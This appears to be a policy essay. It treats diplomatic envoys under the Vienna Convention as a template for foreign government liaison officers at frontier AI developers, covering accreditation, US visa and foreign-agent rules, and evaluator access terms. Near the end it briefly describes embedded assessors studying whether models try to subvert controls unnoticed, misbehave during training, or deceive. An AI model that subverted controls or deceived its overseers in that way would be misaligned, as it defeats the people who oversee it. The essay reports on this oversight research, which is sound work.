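# Diplomatic envoys as a model for government liaison officers at frontier AI developers

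## The three parties: sending government, host state and AI developer

A diplomatic envoy is an official whom one state stations in another to speak for its government and report back to it. States have done this for centuries. Since the 1960s, the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations has set out how a host accepts another state's envoy, what protection the envoy has from the local police and courts, and how the host can have an unwanted envoy removed.

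Some people now want officials, or people in a similar role, to be based at frontier AI developers, the few private companies that build the most capable AI models. Several of these companies are American, so a government elsewhere that wanted its own person inside one would have to post a liaison officer abroad. This government employee would work at or near the company, learn what is going on there, report home and carry messages, but could not give the company orders. Diplomatic law is a natural place to look for a template, because few rules for hosting a foreign government's staff have been used so much. But it is designed for relations between two states, and this arrangement also involves a company.

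### Why governments want more than test results

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the UK's science and technology department, shows how much a government can do without stationing an officer at a developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. They also note that AISI depends on companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share a model. Even when a company cooperates, a pre-release test covers one model at one moment, and the company largely chooses both.

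Developers use new models inside the company before the public sees them, sometimes to help build the next ones, and a dangerous ability can appear at that stage. For this reason, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for legislation from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for federal oversight to cover internal use. In the 2026 essay *Send Them In*, the policy writer Anton Leicht considers an even earlier stage, where the choice that matters may be how a team sets up a training run, before there is a product to test.

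ARI followed its blueprint with *The Frontier Scenario*, a piece of fiction about a company named Unicorn AI. In the story, an internal evaluation that used to take six weeks starts taking two, and the examiner who works in the building every day notices and knows to ask why. Someone reading the finished report in a distant office might see nothing odd. The example illustrates what advocates of residence have in mind, though as fiction it is no evidence of how often this would happen.

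A liaison officer could do all of this without a desk in the developer's building, but a desk probably matters more to the officer than to a bank supervisor. US nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at power plants, where they watch a physical process. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency tends to station staff permanently at large banks, while British regulators tend not to. Bank supervisors mostly examine documents and data, which they can read from anywhere, and AI looks more like banking than nuclear power in this respect. But supervisors can work remotely because the law entitles them to those documents. A liaison officer has no such entitlement, and would learn a good deal simply by being around when people talk.

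### The proposals so far

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Peter Wills for the research organisation GovAI, proposes that governments supervise developers roughly as they supervise banks. Officials could gather non-public information by reading internal documents, observing meetings and interviewing staff at any level, and they would have discretion over how to respond to what they find. A statute would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. At first, the supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

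*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer paper behind Wills's post, recommends supervision only if no other kind of regulation can do the job, the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. Wills thinks frontier AI meets these conditions.

ARI's blueprint would put something similar into American law. It would cover any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A standing team of examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks, would review each company's safety practices, while separate federal teams would test the models. In the fictional version, the company must accept a resident team of ten to twelve people, who see internal test results and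 records of who escalated which problem to whom. The blueprint would also let senior officials halt development or use of a model in an emergency, but an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

Leicht also wants people inside the companies, but from third-party evaluators rather than the government. Evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, would investigate incidents and keep a few people permanently at each developer, where they would read the logs, sit in the cafeteria and ask executives for interviews. Leicht argues that the US government lacks the expertise and that its departments are fighting over who runs AI policy. Leicht also predicts that a safety team would eat elsewhere if government experts joined its table, and that a Slack channel with officials in it would go silent. Leicht considers direct government embedding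 too intrusive as well, and cites the Chinese Communist Party's presence in Chinese industry as an example to avoid. Some developers have begun to admit embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators with continuing access by agreement. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, reported Anthropic's pledge to give them desks and badges. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, described agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November.

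These proposals all rely on the government having power over the company, which makes them hard for a foreign government to adopt. ARI and Leicht write about the US government and American firms. Wills writes about governments in general, but the scheme begins with a statute that the developer has to obey. Even Leicht's stopgap, which needs no new law, relies on companies being afraid to ignore phone calls from the White House. They could more easily ignore a call from London. Parliament can regulate AI products sold in Britain, but it would have great trouble enforcing a ban on an unsupervised training run in California.

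### Envoy, inspector or supervisor

The word "embedded" is often used for three different jobs. An inspector checks whether a company follows an existing written rule. In ARI's blueprint, for example, examiners doing "compliance assurance" check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. A supervisor can require the company to change, and has some discretion over when a change is necessary.

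Eileen Denza's *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, a 2009 introduction to the treaty for the United Nations, lists what embassies have always done: represent the sending state, protect its interests and those of its nationals, negotiate with the host, and observe and report on conditions there. Envoys do this work without a rule to apply or the power to compel anyone.

The liaison officer should be classed as an envoy. The sending government wants the officer to see roughly what a supervisor sees, but it can rely only on courtesy and whatever the two sides have agreed. ARI's story describes its examiners as "guests, not overseers", but their role looks like supervision. When federal testers in the story find that a model is better at hacking than the company had believed, the examiner in charge sends a findings letter with a seven-day deadline, and the company stops using the model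 internally while it works on a fix. ARI would answer that the company is only obeying a threshold it wrote into its own framework, which would make the examiners inspectors. In either case, the company would not have to act on a similar letter from a British liaison officer.

Leicht's evaluators are a closer parallel. They have little authority of their own, and their usefulness depends on being able to call someone in government who can intervene. The British officer could call London, but officials there could only contact the company or Washington.

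An officer this weak might not learn anything. Wills expects companies to cooperate with supervisors partly because openness can lead to lighter supervision, which a liaison officer cannot offer. But a developer may talk more freely to someone who cannot delay a launch or punish it for its answers. Leicht's silent Slack channel suggests otherwise, though Leicht was imagining officials from the developer's own government.

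### The Vienna Convention

By 1648, sovereigns normally dealt with each other through permanent embassies, and over the following century custom came to include immunity for ambassadors and their households, protection for their premises, and exemption from taxes. The International Law Commission, the UN's body for drafting and codifying international law, turned that custom into draft articles in the 1950s. Eighty-one states negotiated the final text in Vienna in March and April 1961, and the treaty came into force three years later, after 22 ratifications. Almost every state is now a party. The rules also bind the few that are not, because lawyers generally regard them as a statement of customary international law, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Privileges and Immunities of Foreign Officials and Diplomatic Premises* (2025) explains.

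Denza attributes the treaty's success to two things. Its central rules had been stable for more than 200 years before they were codified, and every state both sends and receives diplomats. The states at the conference were therefore not divided into permanent hosts and permanent guests. A state that mistreats foreign envoys puts its own at risk, and much of the treaty's enforcement comes from this incentive, known as reciprocity.

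A diplomatic mission has privileges and immunities because it needs them to do its work as the representative of a state, and any benefit to the individual diplomat is incidental. One sign of this is that the sending state can waive a diplomat's immunity. Another is that a local court can hear a claim against junior staff, such as secretaries and translators, if they cause a road accident while off duty. One can apply the same reasoning to a liaison officer by asking, for each protection, whether the officer could do the job without it.

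### A British officer in San Francisco

Suppose AISI posts an officer to a developer in San Francisco. Britain is the sending state and the United States is the host state (the treaty's term is "receiving State"). The developer is an American company with its own building and security desk. The officer has a badge and sits near the safety team, and the British government has asked for regular reports on how the company tests its models and what it uses them for before release.

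If a liaison officer asks for the test results on an unreleased model, the developer can refuse without breaching the Vienna Convention, which puts no duties on companies. The Diplomatic Relations Act, a federal statute, directs US courts to dismiss cases against people entitled to diplomatic immunity, but the developer cannot give the officer that immunity if, for example, a contractor sues. If the developer comes to believe that the officer is a spy, it can cancel the officer's badge the same day, but only the US government can make the officer leave the country.

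| Who can... | Ordinary embassy | British officer at a San Francisco developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| accept the officer | Host state | The US for official status; the developer for entry to its building |
| grant immunity | Host state | The US only |
| expel the officer from the country | Host state | The US only |
| refuse to share what the officer came to learn | Mostly the host state | The developer, or the US by leaning on the developer |

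The embassy arrangement works because the host state is both the party under observation and the party making the promises. An AI developer under observation can promise access to its own building and files, but it cannot make promises about courts, police or borders.

An embassy reports on conditions in the host country, and these surely include the companies that build frontier AI there. A British diplomat who has coffee with OpenAI staff and writes it up for London therefore seems to be doing ordinary diplomatic work. This means the treaty may cover more of the officer's position than it first appears to, provided the United States accepts the officer as a diplomat. The treaty covers the officer's standing toward the American government, but it gives the officer no right of access to the company. Britain would need a separate agreement with the developer for that.

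The United States, as host state, would do much more than issue visas. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to a Politico report relayed in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter White House reason for going first: "Because they're American companies." Seventeen days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed itself, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's access thus depended on the goodwill of the US government as well as that of the companies.

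In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. Unless such an order exempted accredited officials, a British liaison officer already working at the developer would lose access to the models, even with every diplomatic privilege intact. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the directive as a direct expression of Washington's control over any AI company, in a field where developers otherwise decide case by case who gets access.

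No published proposal appears to apply the Vienna Convention to AI developers in any detail. The closest in name is a planned framework for data centres that one country controls on another's soil, which a Swiss official compares to a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies" in Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI*. Daryna Abbakumova observes in Global Challenges' *Diplomatic Relations, Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Threats* (2025) that the Vienna Conventions of 1961 and 1963, which cover diplomats and consuls respectively, govern relations only between states, and that their drafters never imagined diplomats accredited to Silicon Valley. Denmark nevertheless has a tech ambassador, and the European Union has opened an office in Silicon Valley to be near the large companies.

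The 1969 Convention on Special Missions is a warning for anyone drafting rules for liaison officers. It covers temporary delegations that one government sends to another for a particular task, and its drafters started from the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. In Denza's judgment, they paid too little attention to how most special missions differ from permanent embassies, and the convention has attracted only limited support.

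## Accreditation: whose consent an officer needs

The Vienna Convention gives a host state several chances to reject a foreign official, and the official's job determines which apply. The state must approve each ambassador in advance, which it usually doesn't need to do for a second secretary. The treaty has no rule for AI liaison officers, so the first task is to find the existing job most like theirs.

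### The treaty's rules in order

Under Article 2, two states set up diplomatic relations and permanent missions by mutual consent. Britain and the United States did this long ago, so a British liaison officer could join the embassy in Washington. A government without an embassy there would first need US consent to open one.

The strictest rule covers the head of the mission, normally an ambassador. Before Britain can accredit a new ambassador to the United States, Article 4 requires it to obtain the host's consent to that particular person, known as agrément. The host can refuse without giving a reason.

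Article 7 lets the sending state appoint the rest of the staff freely, with some exceptions. The host may ask for the names of military, naval and air attachés in advance, for its approval. Under Article 8, Britain could appoint an American as one of its diplomats in Washington only if the United States agreed, and the United States could withdraw its consent at any time. A host can reserve the same right over citizens of third countries.

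Article 11 deals with numbers and types of staff. If the two states have not agreed on the size of a mission, the host may insist on limits that it considers "reasonable and normal". It may also refuse a whole category of official, provided it does not discriminate between states. The United States could therefore refuse all AI liaison officers, but under this article it could not accept Japan's and reject Britain's. (It could get much the same result by declaring the British officer persona non grata before arrival, which Article 9 allows without reasons.)

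Once the sending state has chosen someone, Article 10 requires it to notify the host's foreign ministry of that person's appointment, arrival and departure. On paper this is only a notice, and the host does not have to reply.

Article 12 may matter most to an officer in San Francisco. It bars a sending state from opening an embassy office outside the embassy's locality without the host state's prior express consent. A room at a developer could well count as an embassy office if the officer used it for embassy work. Britain might argue that it doesn't count because the developer owns the room, but Article 1 defines the premises of a mission by their use, "irrespective of ownership".

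### Why an attaché is a better model than an ambassador

Agrément is for the one person who represents the sending state as a whole. A liaison officer would work under the ambassador on a single technical subject, and AISI might want to replace the officer every year or two as the technology changed. Seeking agrément each time would be out of proportion to the job.

Completely free appointment seems too loose, though, because the United States has an interest in who works near an unreleased model that can break into computer systems. Military attachés raise a similar problem for hosts. They are embassy specialists whose work involves learning about capabilities the host considers sensitive. The treaty lets the host see an attaché's name before the appointment, and the same rule would suit an AI officer rather well.

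As written, the rule covers only military, naval and air attachés. It doesn't cover a civil servant from a British science ministry, even one whose title is "attaché". Britain could offer to submit the name anyway and would lose little by doing so, because some hosts already ask for a lot of information about ordinary staff. Canada, for example, requires a curriculum vitae for every diplomat, consular officer and member of an embassy's technical staff, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Accreditation of foreign representatives*.

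A military attaché's access depends mostly on the host's defence ministry, which is part of the same government that approved the attaché. The State Department, however, could approve an AI officer without any developer's consent. An attaché rule for developers would therefore need to let the company review the name as well, preferably before Britain announced it. A company might reasonably object to someone who had just left a competitor.

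### What the United States adds

American procedure gives the sending state less discretion than Article 7 suggests. The officer first needs an A-1 or A-2 visa, which is for foreign officials. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Officials of foreign governments*, the officer must have been accredited by their own government, must intend to do only official work in the United States, and must have been accepted by the President, the Secretary of State or a consular officer.

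A draft restatement of US law, *Privileges and Immunities of Foreign Officials and Diplomatic and Consular Premises*, describes how acceptance works in practice. The United States treats a diplomatic visa as provisional acceptance and a diplomatic identity card from the State Department as evidence of formal acceptance. To count as a diplomatic agent, anyone below the head of the mission needs one of a fixed set of titles, from minister down to assistant attaché. American courts treat the department's decision about a person's status as conclusive. If the department turned the British officer down, a judge would not overrule it on the ground that Article 7 lets Britain appoint freely.

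The US notification requirement is also broader than the treaty's. *Notification of Foreign Official Status* (1996), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an embassy to tell the State Department's Office of Protocol as soon as any employee of its government arrives to work at an embassy, a consulate or a "miscellaneous foreign government office". The rule also covers Americans who work for foreign missions.

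Nationality could be a serious obstacle. The United States does not normally accept its own citizens or permanent residents as foreign diplomats. A 2006 edition of the State Department manual explains that governments have traditionally been unwilling to give up jurisdiction over their own nationals. But many of the people best able to understand a developer's safety work already live around San Francisco. A British researcher with a green card who left OpenAI to join AISI would satisfy Article 8 but would probably still not qualify.

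The State Department has also restricted where diplomats can live. In July 1989 it told embassies in a note, *Status of offices of Diplomatic missions outside of WashDC area*, that it would accept no new embassy offices outside the Washington area and would not accredit anyone living elsewhere as a diplomatic agent. It exempted states that already had a written agreement. Until then it had tolerated some trade and finance offices in New York headed by accredited diplomats, but it had come to think that modern business made them less necessary, and a few had caused problems. When the head of such an office left, the office had to join a consulate or, if the country had no consulate in New York, become a miscellaneous foreign government office, whose staff have no diplomatic status or immunity.

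The policy may have changed by 2026, but practice on the West Coast is consistent with it. *Diplomatic Officers*, an undated page in the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's manual, tells deputies that they are unlikely to meet a diplomat in a case where immunity matters, because diplomats are in Washington or New York. If the policy still applies, Britain cannot post an accredited diplomat to live in San Francisco unless the State Department makes an exception.

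### Dealing with the government and dealing with the company

When an embassy has official business with the host state, Article 41(2) requires it to deal with or through the foreign ministry, or another ministry that the two sides have agreed on. States do not always apply this strictly. The *驻华使馆礼宾指南*, the Chinese foreign ministry's protocol guide for embassies in Beijing, allows an embassy to contact other government departments directly if the ambassador wants to call on their officials. The State Department instructs American posts abroad to send correspondence with foreign governments through the embassy, but lets its consulates write directly to local and provincial authorities.

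Suppose the British officer wants to know what CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found when it tested a model. Because this is business with the host state, the officer formally has to ask through the State Department. The two governments could agree that Commerce will take such questions directly, and they probably should, since a protocol office is likely to slow down a technical query.

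The rule covers only business with the state, so the officer can email the developer's head of safety without asking the State Department, but the head of safety can ignore the email. The treaty provision that comes closest to helping is Article 25, which requires the host to give a mission "full facilities" for its functions. Britain might argue that these facilities include a conversation with the developer. But Article 3 describes the relevant function as finding out about conditions in the host state by "lawful means", and it would be a stretch to read the two articles together as requiring the United States to open a private company's files.

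### Government offices around San Francisco

Denmark was the first country to appoint an ambassador to the technology industry, in 2017. It reasoned that companies such as Google, Apple and Microsoft affected it as much as other countries did (Fortune, 2017). The first ambassador was Casper Klynge, a career diplomat and former ambassador to Indonesia. According to Diplomatic Courier, the work resembled any other diplomat's and included attracting investment to Denmark and promoting Danish exports.

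Denmark's tech ambassador is not an ambassador in the treaty's sense, because Article 14 describes ambassadors as accredited to heads of state and a company has no power to receive credentials. The office's legal status in California appears to be consular. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador gives its American address as 299 California Avenue in Palo Alto, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark lists its consulate general in the same building. A shared address does not establish each staff member's status, but it would fit the State Department's 1989 policy.

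CPD Blog's *Fieldnotes from the Bay*, written for a University of Southern California site on public diplomacy by a researcher who visited in 2024, is the fullest outside description of the office. The staff of five diplomats and two interns described knocking on the doors of local politicians, opening lines of communication with technology companies and meeting other countries' diplomats. They saw a turning point in 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg first appeared before Congress and the industry realised that its reputation was at risk. On this account, companies became easier to talk to because they were worried about politics, and Denmark's diplomatic status made little difference.

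There is no sign that any company promised Denmark access to documents, staff or unreleased products. There is also little evidence of what the post achieved, and most of it comes from Denmark. In *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*, the office announced that the ambassador would move to Copenhagen and leave a team in California. The ambassador said that dialogue with the big American companies had matured enough for the team to handle the daily work. That may be true, but a government that wanted to scale down the post would probably have given the same explanation.

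The legal position of the European Union's San Francisco office, which opened in 2022, is somewhat clearer. According to *EU opens new Office in San Francisco to reinforce its Digital Diplomacy*, from the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, the office works under the authority of the EU's Delegation in Washington, which functions much like an embassy. A job notice, the EU Delegation to the United States' *Office Support Agent (San Francisco office of the Delegation)* (2025), also describes the office as part of the Delegation. This looks like the kind of outlying mission office that the State Department ruled out in 1989, so the US government may have made an exception, or the staff may have a lesser status. The office began in space shared with the Irish consulate and was still renting a corner of it when the CPD Blog researcher visited.

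The EU office's job is to promote and explain European digital rules. Its first head, Gerard de Graaf, had worked on two of the largest, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and its key staff come from the European Commission's digital department rather than the diplomatic service. The visiting researcher found that the staff spent more effort on state legislators in Sacramento, who were drafting similar laws, than on visiting company headquarters. The office has also hosted political visitors, and EEAS describes a trip by the president of the European Parliament, Roberta Metsola, to meet technology companies and investors. Companies have a reason to take such meetings because the Commission can enforce its rules against them in Europe, but they appear to have agreed only to meetings.

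AISI's own plan came closest to the liaison officer. In May 2024, the British government announced that AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, would open an office in San Francisco that summer. UKAuthority reported that a research director would lead a team of technical staff, who would recruit locally and engage with the largest AI companies. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* named Anthropic and OpenAI among them, and listed closer ties with the American institute as another aim. The announcement did not specify the staff's legal status, and later accounts of what the office achieved, or of anything a company agreed to because of it, are hard to find. A team recruited in the Bay Area would also include people whom the State Department, because of their nationality, does not normally accept as diplomats.

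By the time of the CPD Blog visit, nearly forty foreign governments and organisations had opened West Coast offices to deal with the technology sector or had given that task to existing consulates. Austria and Brazil, for example, made technology a priority for their consuls general. These offices show that the United States will tolerate foreign officials whose main job is dealing with its technology companies. None of the three described here is known to have stationed an official in a company's offices.

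### Comparing the legal routes

A consular post is the obvious alternative to a diplomatic one, and Britain already has a consulate general in San Francisco. Under the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, a consul's functions include finding out about commercial and scientific life in the host state and reporting on it. That description fits the liaison officer's work at least as well as the one in the 1961 treaty. The officer would need recognition from the State Department and would have immunity only for official acts, which is less than a diplomat gets. Serious business with Washington would still go through the embassy.

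A special mission is temporary and also needs the host's consent. It might suit a team investigating a serious incident at a developer for six weeks, but it does not suit a permanent post. Neither Britain nor the United States has ratified the 1969 convention that covers such missions.

The two governments could also negotiate their own terms. Article 47 of the 1961 treaty permits states to give each other's staff better treatment than it requires, and the Diplomatic Relations Act allows the President to do so on a reciprocal basis. *Privileges and Immunities of Foreign Officials and Diplomatic and Consular Premises* gives two examples. In a 1993 exchange of notes, Canada and the United States gave administrative and technical staff at each other's embassies the same immunity as diplomats. Taiwan and the United States have no diplomatic relations, but their representative offices signed an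 agreement on privileges and immunities in 2013. An agreement between Britain and the United States could let an officer live in San Francisco, allow green card holders to serve, and name the Commerce Department as the point of contact. But the United States would have to agree, and might ask to place an American officer at Google DeepMind in London in return.

Finally, Britain could skip official status and sign a contract with the developer. The AI Security Institute already has a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind. A contract can provide things that diplomatic law cannot, such as a badge, a schedule of meetings and a list of documents, but not a visa or any protection from American courts. It also does not prevent the US government from getting involved, as AISI found in September 2026.

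On every route, the officer needs the developer's agreement to work inside the building. The table lists what else Britain would need.

| Route | Consent needed besides the developer's | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diplomat attached to the Washington embassy | State Department, including consent to the location | The 1989 policy against diplomats living outside Washington |
| Consular officer in San Francisco | State Department | Less protection than a diplomat has |
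| Special mission | US government, for each task | Temporary by definition |
| Bilateral status agreement | US government, by negotiation | Washington has to want one |
| Contract with the developer alone | A US visa | No official standing |

A consular post combined with a contract looks like the most practical choice. It needs no exception to the 1989 policy, and other governments have long used consulates in much the same way. A bilateral agreement would be better if Britain could get one.

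### Registering as a foreign agent

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and disclose what they do. Section 3(a) of the Act exempts accredited diplomats and consular officers while they keep to their recognised functions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption under section 3(a) of the Act*, a consular officer qualifies once the Secretary of State formally recognises them, even provisionally. The exemption is personal and does not extend to "an office, bureau, or other entity". If Britain put one exempt consul in charge of an AISI office in San Francisco, the exemption would not cover the office or its other staff, who would each need their own grounds for exemption.

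Reading test results and reporting on them to London would probably not require registration anyway, because the Act mainly covers attempts to influence American policy or opinion. An officer who pressed the Commerce Department, on instructions from London, to hold back a model would be much more likely to have to register. The Act also exempts foreign officials who are not diplomats, but only if they are not American citizens and the State Department has their names and duties on public record. The second condition is a good reason to file the notification forms properly, even for an officer who expects no immunity.

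A separate criminal statute, section 951 of title 18 of the US Code, applies to anyone who acts in the United States under the direction of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General, whether or not the activity is political. The maximum sentence is ten years. Recognised diplomats and consular officers are exempt, as are officials whom a foreign government openly acknowledges. A British officer with a badge and a published job title should therefore be exempt, but an employee of the developer who quietly agreed to keep the British government informed could be prosecuted.

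### The consents a British officer needs, in order

Suppose Britain takes the consular route to place its officer at the San Francisco developer and wants to minimize the risk of a late refusal.

1. **The US government agrees to the idea.** No treaty article requires this separate step for an extra consular officer, but after the White House's intervention in September 2026 it would be reckless to skip it. The reversal in October was about testing models, and nobody should assume it covers a resident official.
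2. **The developer agrees to host an officer.** This should be in writing and cover entry to the building, since nothing that follows can supply it.
3. **The developer and the State Department both accept the person.** Britain submits the name to each before announcing it, in the way that it might for a military attaché. Someone with US citizenship or a green card is likely to run into difficulty here.
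4. **A US consular officer grants the visa.** The application has to show that the British government has accredited the officer and that the officer will do only official work.
5. **The State Department recognises the officer.** The British embassy notifies the Office of Protocol on arrival, using form DSP-110. Formal recognition, even if provisional, also brings the exemption from registering as a foreign agent.
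6. **The US government clears access to any restricted model.** This arises only if an export-control order like the one of June 2026 is in force and makes no exception for accredited officials.

If Britain wanted the officer to be a full diplomat, it would also need the State Department's express consent to a posting outside Washington. It should ask for that at the start, because if the Department refused, Britain would have to post the officer at the consulate instead.

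## Access to the developer: what an officer may see, and who can refuse it

Those consents allow the British officer to live in San Francisco and enter the developer's building, but they do not determine what the officer may see there. In 2026, what outsiders saw inside AI developers depended on their agreements with each company, and the US government intervened more than once to restrict what those companies could share with foreigners.

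### What the treaty lets an officer find out

Article 3(1)(d) of the Vienna Convention makes it part of a mission's job to learn about "conditions and developments" in the host state by lawful means and report them home. Article 26 lets the mission's members travel freely, except in zones where the host restricts entry for national security. Article 41(1) requires them to obey local law and stay out of the host's internal affairs, even when immunity prevents a local court from enforcing those duties. The 1963 convention has similar rules for consuls, so an officer attached to the San Francisco consulate would be in much the same position.

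Under these rules, the officer can read everything the developer publishes, attend conferences, have lunch with its researchers and look at a data centre from the road. But the freedom of movement in Article 26 covers only the conduct of the host state's officials, so the United States does not breach it when a developer refuses to let the officer in. The officer also needs the company's permission to use its computers. Unauthorized access is a crime under American law, so an officer who logged in with an engineer's borrowed password would no longer be using lawful means.

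Under the national security exception, the US government could also keep the officer out of a developer's most sensitive site by declaring it a restricted zone, even if the developer wanted to let the officer in.

### Where reporting becomes economic espionage

The treaty does not define espionage and relies on the host state's law. CCDCOE's *Diplomatic and consular law*, a legal reference page from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, explains that a mission may collect intelligence in any way compatible with that law. Most states criminalise espionage, including economic espionage, and a diplomat who commits it also breaches Article 41. The United States can therefore narrow what counts as lawful reporting by changing its statutes.

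The main American statute here is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. It sets a maximum prison sentence of 15 years for taking, copying or passing on a trade secret without authorization, while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. A trade secret is, roughly, information that has economic value because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

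Much of what a liaison officer would want to see probably fits that definition, including training methods, plans for computing power and test results on unreleased models. The officer also works to benefit a foreign government, so whether the officer is reporting or spying will usually depend on whether the developer authorized the disclosure.

If the head of safety shows the officer test results under a written agreement that allows the officer to report them to London, sending them is ordinary reporting. If an unhappy engineer secretly gives the officer the same results on a memory stick, both of them may have committed a crime. It is harder to judge a case where a researcher mentions at lunch, unprompted and perhaps without permission, that a big training run has gone badly. A prosecution seems unlikely, but the company could reasonably feel that the officer had abused its hospitality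 by sending the remark to London.

The agreement should therefore name who can authorize a disclosure and which subjects they can discuss. It also needs a procedure for things the officer hears by accident.

An employee would take a bigger risk by warning the British officer about a danger than by warning an American one. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official to report a suspected violation of law, but this doesn't cover disclosures to a British civil servant. The officer should explain this to the developer's staff early, even though it will discourage some of them from talking.

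### Voluntary testing by governments

Governments currently get most of their access by testing models. CAISI, the American testing centre, has agreements with five developers, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024 and later renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since joined. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do related research. AISI also tests models before release, and Stan notes that the developers take part voluntarily.

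Neither government appears to have published a full testing agreement, so outsiders cannot easily tell how long the testers get with a model or what a company must do with their findings. The publicly described arrangements cover model testing, which can be done from another city. They would not entitle anyone to attend a meeting or ask why a team had changed its plans.

The two institutes do not have equal standing with American companies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for the US government to preview certain models before any other "trusted partner", as RUSI explains. The preview is nominally voluntary. The threshold that determines which models it covers is classified, so a British tester cannot know in advance which ones the Americans will want to see first.

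RUSI also observes that developers are reluctant to open up to the European Union's AI Office because it is a regulator, one that can legally demand access to some models. This somewhat supports the idea that a developer might talk more freely to a liaison officer with no power over it. But this is only one remark about one office, and a company wary of a regulator may be just as wary of a foreign government.

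### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The terms they announced later are probably the best guide to what a developer might offer a liaison officer.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

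Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic's reasoning was that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the evidence behind them, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can read that evidence and tell the public what it implies about risk. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

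### OpenAI's terms for its four assessors

OpenAI's programme, which it described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, began in November with four organisations, each with its own assignment:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether anyone would notice, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
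- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- **Goodfire** analyses the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- **Transluce** is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts, and documents that make the company's safety case. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce may publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce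 says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who works on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is the AI industry's closest equivalent to agrément, the host state's consent to a new ambassador, though OpenAI's agreement with Transluce lists some grounds for refusal and a host state need not give any. A British officer should expect similar screening, and Britain should ask for a similar list of grounds.

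The tightest limits are on conversation. Apollo Research's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Von Arx thinks access to employees matters because they "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

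Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal, as Mowshowitz reports.

| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | A separate assignment for each organisation |
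| Veto over publication | None | No general veto, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can ask for it to protect confidential information |
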